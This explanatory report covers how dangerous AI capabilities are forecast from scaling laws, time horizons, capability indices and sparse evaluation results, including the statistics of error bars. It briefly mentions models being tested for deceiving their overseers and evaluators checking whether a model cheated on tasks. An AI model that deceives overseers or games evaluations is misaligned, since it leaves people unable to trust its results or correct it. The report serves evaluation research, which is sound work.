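# Testing scaling-based forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities against sparse evaluation results

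## What is forecast, and which tests check it

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are predictions of when AI models will be able to do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Developers, governments and independent evaluators produce them by extrapolating how capabilities change with the computing power used in training, calendar time, or models' general ability. The forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. That group changes within months. OpenAI's o3 belonged to it in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in the spring of 2026.

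The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its account of testing practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), explains that early warning of a worrying model gives a company time to find experts, choose its tests and prepare safeguards.

Such extrapolation is patterned on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, its training data or its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Performance here usually means how well the model predicts the next piece of text, which developers can measure throughout training. Using text prediction to forecast a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks requires further assumptions. In April 2025 the Forum described the science of predicting capabilities as "nascent".

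### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A good explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a novice, who has no centrifuges, but may be of considerable help to a state that already has the industrial base. A test score therefore means little until the evaluator has specified an actor and an outcome.

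Developers mainly test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or do AI research and development autonomously. Some also test whether it can deceive its overseers. They include AI research because a model that automates it could speed up progress in everything else. The domains differ in how realistic a safe test can be. A cyber operation happens entirely on computers, so an evaluator can build a realistic imitation. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, which a test on a computer leaves out.

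Test results inform decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Several developers have published safety policies that define thresholds, mostly in words rather than as test scores. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a recent example, Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Under this policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra judged from the public evidence that it already had. Vague thresholds therefore make forecasts of when a model will cross them vague as well.

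### Kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models questions in chemistry and biology and compares their scores with those of people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. These experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Frontier models have since scored far above 38% in biology. But knowing the answers is far from laboratory competence, and the institute also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and troubleshoot failed experiments.

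In an agent task, the model works on a computer through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its successive steps. A program then checks the result. Many cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver exploits a planted weakness to recover a hidden string of text. AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty. Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but an intruder needs to use many skills in sequence.

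Cyber ranges test whether a model can plan and carry out an attack from beginning to end on a simulated network with vulnerabilities. One range at the institute represents a company network and requires 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A range provides richer evidence than a set of isolated puzzles but takes much more work to build.

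Trials with human users measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people achieve. Experimenters randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, or with a newer or older one. Two biology studies that CSIS describes show why the choice of task matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did physical laboratory work, and mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage task.

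Trials can also test whether AI speeds up research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

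### The time horizon

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, and each test loses its use once models score near the maximum, a state called saturation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a common unit for agent tasks: human working time. The time horizon of a model is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, the evaluators time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks several times, and fit a curve to the successes and failures:

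P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the probability of success is one half for any b.

A model with a 50% horizon h of 2 hours and b = 1 has a 1/(1 + 2), or one in three, chance of succeeding at a 4-hour task. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which 1/(1 + t/h) = 0.8, so t is h/4, or 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon is h/99, a little over a minute. Horizons this short help explain why METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many very short tasks that are hard to design and time. In the actual data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.8 and 1.

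The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours can succeed reliably on some 2-hour tasks and fail reliably on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The reference person used to measure task length is also closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. When METR tried models on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same faults.

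Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to models' horizons by release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) to o3 in 2025 (110 minutes), and found a doubling time of 207 days. If the trend continues, horizons will reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The date is sensitive to the doubling time. A working month is about six and a half doublings from o3's horizon, so a doubling time of 207 days puts it around the end of 2028. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would move the date to the summer of 2027.

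Equal proportional increases in human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI varies with human completion time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Anyone who extends a straight line through past doublings of the horizon assumes that the relationship between time and difficulty stays regular at lengths that few tasks have yet covered.

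### Elicitation

A measured horizon also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools, token budget (the amount of text a model may process and produce) and agent software to bring out what a model can do. When METR moved its tests to a new software system, o3's estimated horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. Most of the other models METR compared showed no clear difference.

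Evaluators therefore state the conditions of their tests. AISI's 80% horizon for cyber tasks applies to a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Real attackers may use more tokens or remove a model's safety training, so some developers keep versions that rarely refuse requests, solely for testing. Elicitation methods also improve after release, sometimes quickly, and the Forum warns that an ability nobody could elicit from a model at launch may become accessible months later. If a forecast doesn't specify the level of elicitation, people can dispute whether a later result confirmed it.

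### Why the informative tests are few

Benchmark comparisons between a new model and an older one take days. Closer tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to harm take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. The Forum calls simulations of a whole threat scenario, including trials with novices, "extremely resource intensive", and they may not be feasible for every model. Developers therefore tend to start with the quicker, simpler tests and go further only when those don't rule out a problem.

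Expert time is part of the expense. The original time-horizon study used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and on the two suites with the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Measurement also gets harder as models improve. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest are estimates. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

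Running the model takes less time than the human work around it. METR has the model attempt each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, which could in principle be done in a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check whether the model cheated. METR has limited staff, so it skips some model releases. In May 2026, its published list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

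Independent researchers have less data. Peters (2025), who applied the time-horizon method to offensive cyber tasks at his own expense, could afford only one attempt per task and estimated most of the human completion times with help from an AI model. He calculated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months. He could not include some older models because they were no longer available, and outside researchers cannot add a model to the trend once its developer has withdrawn it. The same problem is one reason METR re-measured only 14 of 33 models for its revised suite.

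The terms of access can also limit what evaluators may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but outside forecasters cannot use the redacted evidence.

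Forecasters thus have much more data on general capabilities than on dangerous ones. General benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding are cheap enough to run on almost every new model, and a general capability index can combine the results into one number per model. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure the ability of interest more directly, but they provide only a few results, with wide error bars. METR's revised trend rests on 11 models that were state of the art at release, and a laboratory trial covers a single generation of models. With so few results, new ones can change an estimated trend substantially. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the cyber doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models performed above both trends.

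The obvious remedy is to predict the scarce dangerous-capability results from the plentiful data on ordinary abilities. That works only if ordinary and dangerous abilities rise together in a stable way, and only the few dangerous-capability results can test that assumption. The assumption is weakest near a capability threshold, where, as the Forum points out, a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.

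## Predicting a test score from compute, date or general ability

Training compute can be used to forecast benchmark scores because more compute lowers a model's training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and a lower loss should raise its score. The relationship between compute and loss is predictable enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities also depend on the relationship between loss and a particular score, which is much less predictable.

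### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, and the training loss is the average over all positions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

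This average falls along a smooth curve as models grow. The most widely used formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also adopt, is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from smaller models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer always splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce that part by about 11%.

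The curve is visible only if researchers tune the small models well, by searching for good values of settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit compound when researchers extrapolate far.

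### From loss to a test score

The probability that a model answers a question correctly depends on its loss on the correct answer, whereas the training loss is an average over every token of every document. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that these losses can differ, especially when the training data contain nothing like the question. A model's average loss could fall because it became better at predicting news reports, while its ability to exploit a software flaw stayed the same.

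Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which consist of examination questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. A forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 could not have told from those four benchmarks' scores that they were about to improve.

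Equal loss means equal ability only when the training data are the same. Some text is easier to predict, so losses on different data are not comparable. Researchers who compare models from different sources therefore measure their loss on a common validation text, but the choice of that text can change the conclusion. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On one benchmark of common-sense reasoning, both groups scored the same at a given loss when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was computer code. On a question-answering benchmark, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. Loss is therefore most useful to developers who know the training data and can hold them fixed, which outside forecasters usually can't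 do.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example of a developer recording predictions before it had the results. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

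OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult they were for smaller models. For each group, it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that succeed) and extrapolated from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

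Averaging was important to this success. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse with scale, while the average over a group of problems follows an approximate power law. The method also needs problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts, since nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. This excludes tasks that current models never complete but a future model might, which are the tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

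One task in the report shows how a trend can mislead. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### One-step and two-step forecasts

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. The standard choice is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which gives 50% at u = 0 and flattens towards 0% and 100%. A curve that turns an input into an expected score in this way is called a link function.

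Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) set out two ways to use it. The one-step route predicts the score y directly from an input x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute:

y = σ(ax + b)

The two-step route first predicts a measure of general ability, z, and then converts it into a score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Substituting the expression for z gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which has the same form as the one-step formula. The two methods differ in which data determine the constants. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line for z only to frontier models, those that no earlier model (or model trained with less compute) had beaten. They fitted the curve from z to the score on all models, since weak models also help show which score goes with which level of ability. The scarce results of a dangerous-capability test then need to determine only e and f, because general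 benchmarks determine c and d.

As an invented example, suppose the best current model has an index value of 150 and the best value rises by 14 points a year, so the best value after t years is z = 14t + 150. Suppose also that scores on a cyber test follow y = σ(0.2(z − 160)), where the midpoint, 160, is the index value at which a model scores 50%, and the slope, 0.2, sets how fast scores rise around it. The current model is 10 points below the midpoint, so its expected score is σ(−2), or 12%. In a year the best value should reach 164, which gives an expected score of σ(0.8), or 69%.

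Suppose the index forecast is 5 points too low and the best model reaches 169. Its expected score is then 86%, so the score forecast is 17 percentage points too low. The index rises 5 points in about four months at this rate. The same error would hardly matter near the top of the curve, where a rise from 180 to 185 raises the expected score from 98% to 99%.

Errors in the link function can distort forecasts just as much. A curve with a midpoint of 163.3 and a slope of 0.15 gives 12% at 150, as the original curve does. At 140 it gives 3% instead of 2%, a difference of about half a task on a 50-task test, but at 164 it gives 52% instead of 69%. Results from weak models can't distinguish these curves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite Owen (2024) when noting that scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve against compute and time, and that forecasting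 is especially hard before models reach its steep part.

### Compute, date or an index

Compute has the clearest causal connection to ability, but outsiders often don't know how much a model used. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, and by 2025 the figure was no longer public for most frontier models. Raw compute can also mislead. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train a smaller model on more data than would give the lowest loss with the same compute. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the minimum that would have achieved the same loss. Their figure still omits later training stages and the compute a model uses while answering.

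Training methods also improve, so a curve fitted to older models tends to underestimate how well newer models perform with the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, though their estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

A model's release date is always known, and a forecaster who wants to know what models will do next January doesn't have to predict the date first. The date predicts ability only because compute has grown and training methods have improved over time, so it works less well if either rate changes. It is also suited only to frontier models, since developers release weak and strong models in the same month.

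A measure of general ability is closer to the score that forecasters want to predict, and it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. In Pimpale and colleagues' check on past data, the most accurate method predicted such a measure from the date, then predicted the score from that measure. One measure they used was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no maximum, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes over time. Measures built from benchmark scores avoid this problem but continually need results on tests that models haven't saturated.

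### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law for a single family of models usually rests on three to five models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to combine families that differ in how efficiently they use compute. They assume that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute.

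They applied principal component analysis to standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among the models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

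If S stands for a model's values on these components, the law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

y = σ(β·S + α)

C is training compute, and each family has its own θ and ν. The weights β and the constant α are the same for all families, so a forecaster can estimate them from every model with benchmark results, including models whose compute is secret.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones. In the test most relevant to dangerous capabilities, they held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores from standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The predictions were accurate, even though the models used for fitting scored more than ten percentage points lower, and they depended heavily on programming ability. Predicting a cyber result from general benchmarks is the same kind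 of inference. But the top 10% on each benchmark included very few models, and the agent tasks of 2024 were far simpler than an attack on a whole network.

The method can't predict when a capability will arrive without a separate forecast of how S will grow, because S can only be calculated for models that already have benchmark results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method fits the chosen benchmarks too closely because it ignores measurement error. Kearns's alternative, in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores with some error, predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

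### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Principal component analysis works best when nearly every model has taken nearly every test. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their scores. Over longer periods, a much larger share of scores is missing, because evaluators stop using saturated benchmarks and seldom run new ones on old models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this situation. Ho and colleagues, who describe the original version, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

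The index uses a method from educational testing, where students may sit different examinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

y = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

In this formula, C_m is the model's capability (not its compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or compute.

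Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model took only benchmark 1 and scored 50%, a new model took only benchmark 2 and also scored 50%, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. A third model took both and scored 73% on benchmark 1 and 27% on benchmark 2. The third model is 10 points above the difficulty of benchmark 1 and 10 points below that of benchmark 2. So benchmark 2 is 20 points harder, and the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one. The real calculation combines many such comparisons, which don't agree perfectly, and gives each model a range of plausible capability values.

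Epoch sets the index's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable a model is. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Slopes vary widely between benchmarks. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The same error in a forecast of the index therefore produces a much larger error in the predicted score on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

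The estimated difficulty of a new, hard test is likely to be too high. Ho and colleagues explain that when few models have done well on a benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about where the steep part begins. Such an overestimate for a dangerous-capability test would lead a forecaster to expect high scores later than they actually arrive.

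A single number also hides each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than their capability values predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Still, the index predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

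The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch also publishes a Cyber ECI, for which it added 34 cyber benchmarks. This index can show that a model is better at cyber tasks than its general ability would suggest, or that cyber ability jumped at one release. It can't show whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over the years, because the calculation scales each domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

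### Why scores on long tasks can jump

A steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise on a task with many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as the attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network does, and a model must get every step right. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^32. That probability is 0.08% at p = 0.80, 19% at p = 0.95 and 72% at p = 0.99. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes at first and then a rapid increase.

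Counting partial progress gives an earlier warning. In the same example, the average number of steps a model completes before its first failure is about 4 at p = 0.80, 15 at 0.95 and 27 at 0.99. In real attacks, steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again. If a model with p = 0.80 could retry each failed step once, its success rate per step would be 0.96 and it would complete the whole task 27% of the time, instead of 0.08%. A forecast of a multi-step result therefore depends heavily on assumptions about recovery from errors.

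### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be responsible, but Google's PaLM, a much larger model, later beat chance without the significant design changes they had proposed.

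*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If an answer earns credit only when every digit is right, accuracy on long sums behaves like p^32 above and can jump while the skill improves gradually. Giving credit for each correct digit would produce a smooth curve. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

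Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also found jumps on classification tasks, where a model chooses one of a few options and there is no partial credit.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Du and colleagues rescored two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics, including the probability that the model assigned to the right option, and the improvement still began at a loss of about 2.2. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained to do addition from different random starting points, their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. Chance in training can therefore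 determine whether a particular model acquires an ability.

Ruan and colleagues, however, found that some apparent jumps came from having too few models. With five models spread over a wide range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a break. They examined four of Wei and colleagues' tasks using many more models and saw S-shaped curves. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where scores would start rising sharply. Their predictions also held for models released after they published the formulas, including Llama 3.1 405B.

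Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% but also raises that of a wrong answer from 25% to 35%, it still chooses a wrong answer. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

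A continuous measure of a dangerous capability, such as the number of attack steps completed, is better for seeing progress early. But the harm can depend on whether the whole attack succeeds, since an intruder who completes 27 of 32 steps may not have reached the data. Even if a jump in the success rate can be predicted from a smoother measure, the rate may rise from negligible to substantial in a short time.

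### How often scores scale regularly

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often benchmark scores improve predictably as loss falls, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely fitted a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

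The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general rate of failure. It also depends on Lourie, Hu and Cho's standard, which counts a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although a logistic link function could fit such a rise once enough models had reached its steep part. Some irregularity may also come from the range of models tested. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a group with a wider range of losses showed a clearer trend.

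A task can scale regularly in one study but not in another, which is the more troubling result for forecasters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, including different numbers of answer choices. Forecasters therefore need to check that earlier models' scores on the test they want to predict, measured under the same conditions, follow the proposed curve.

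## How much one evaluation result can tell

Every score that forecasters fit or predict is an estimate. An evaluator runs a model on a limited number of tasks and infers how it would do on a much wider range of similar work. Error bars cover random error, which comes from the choice of tasks and from chance variation between runs. They don't cover systematic error, such as that caused by a token budget too small for the longest tasks, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce it.

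### Error bars for small tests

Suppose a model attempts n independent tasks once each and succeeds on a share s of them. The usual estimate of the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score, is:

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

A score of 50% on 40 tasks has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 35% to 65%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. If one link function predicts 69% for a new model and another predicts 52%, a result of 60% on 40 tasks is compatible with both.

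If a model passes or fails every task, this formula gives an interval with no width. With six successes out of six, for example, s(1 − s) is zero and the interval contains only 100%, as though the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the formula's intervals are too narrow in less extreme cases too. On tests of 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

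A model with a true success rate of p has a probability of p^6 of succeeding on all six of six tasks. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower bound is the value of p at which p^6 = 0.025, which is 54%. Bowyer and colleagues consider this exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, too cautious in practice. They prefer the Wilson interval, which gives a lower bound of 61%, or a Bayesian interval, which gives 59% if all success rates were equally likely beforehand. By any of these methods, a perfect score on six tasks is compatible with a model that fails about two tasks in five.

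A comparison between two models can be more precise if both attempt the same tasks. If each model scores about 50% on a separate set of 40 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points. If they attempt the same 40 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 15 points, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to move both scores in the same direction.

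### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 runs by three models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Some variation remained even at the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token. Runs diverged early, and small differences grew into different solution strategies.

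Repeated runs average out this noise, but they provide no information about tasks outside the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variance. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average score is:

Var = (τ² + w/N)/M

Here τ² is the variance in the model's true success rate across tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs per task reduce only the w/N term, while extra tasks reduce both terms. In one of Miller's examples, the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so τ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6. On 40 tasks, the margin of error would be 15.5 points with one run per task, 10.0 points with eight runs, and 8.9 points with unlimited runs.

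Evaluators often estimate intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval, and its width depends on whether they redraw runs or whole tasks. If a model always succeeds on five tasks and always fails on five others, with 100 runs of each, redrawing runs within each task gives a score of exactly 50% every time, so the interval has no width. Redrawing whole tasks gives an interval of about 20% to 80%, because the mix of easy and hard tasks varies between samples.

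The zero-width interval correctly describes how much the score would change if the evaluator repeated the same ten tasks. Forecasters usually want to know about a wider class of tasks, such as intrusions into company networks, so they need the interval from redrawing tasks. Even this interval assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the class. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

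A related mistake is to pool all the runs and treat them as independent. In Miller's example, pooling eight runs on each of 40 tasks would give a margin of 5.5 points instead of 10.0. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48, so the developers resampled whole tasks. At that correlation, 320 runs on 40 tasks contain about as much information as 73 independent results.

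Different tasks can also resemble one another. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so its bootstrap resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task.

### The precision of a time horizon

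METR's method gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of this interval is more than 11 times the bottom, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days. In a January 2026 note for METR, a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon study said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals for earlier models had usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they widened as models approached the limit of the task suite.

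The long-run trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since GPT-2, so a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope. An error that affects only the longest tasks is more serious, because only recent models can do those tasks. The human times for most of these tasks are estimates rather than measurements, and if they were consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

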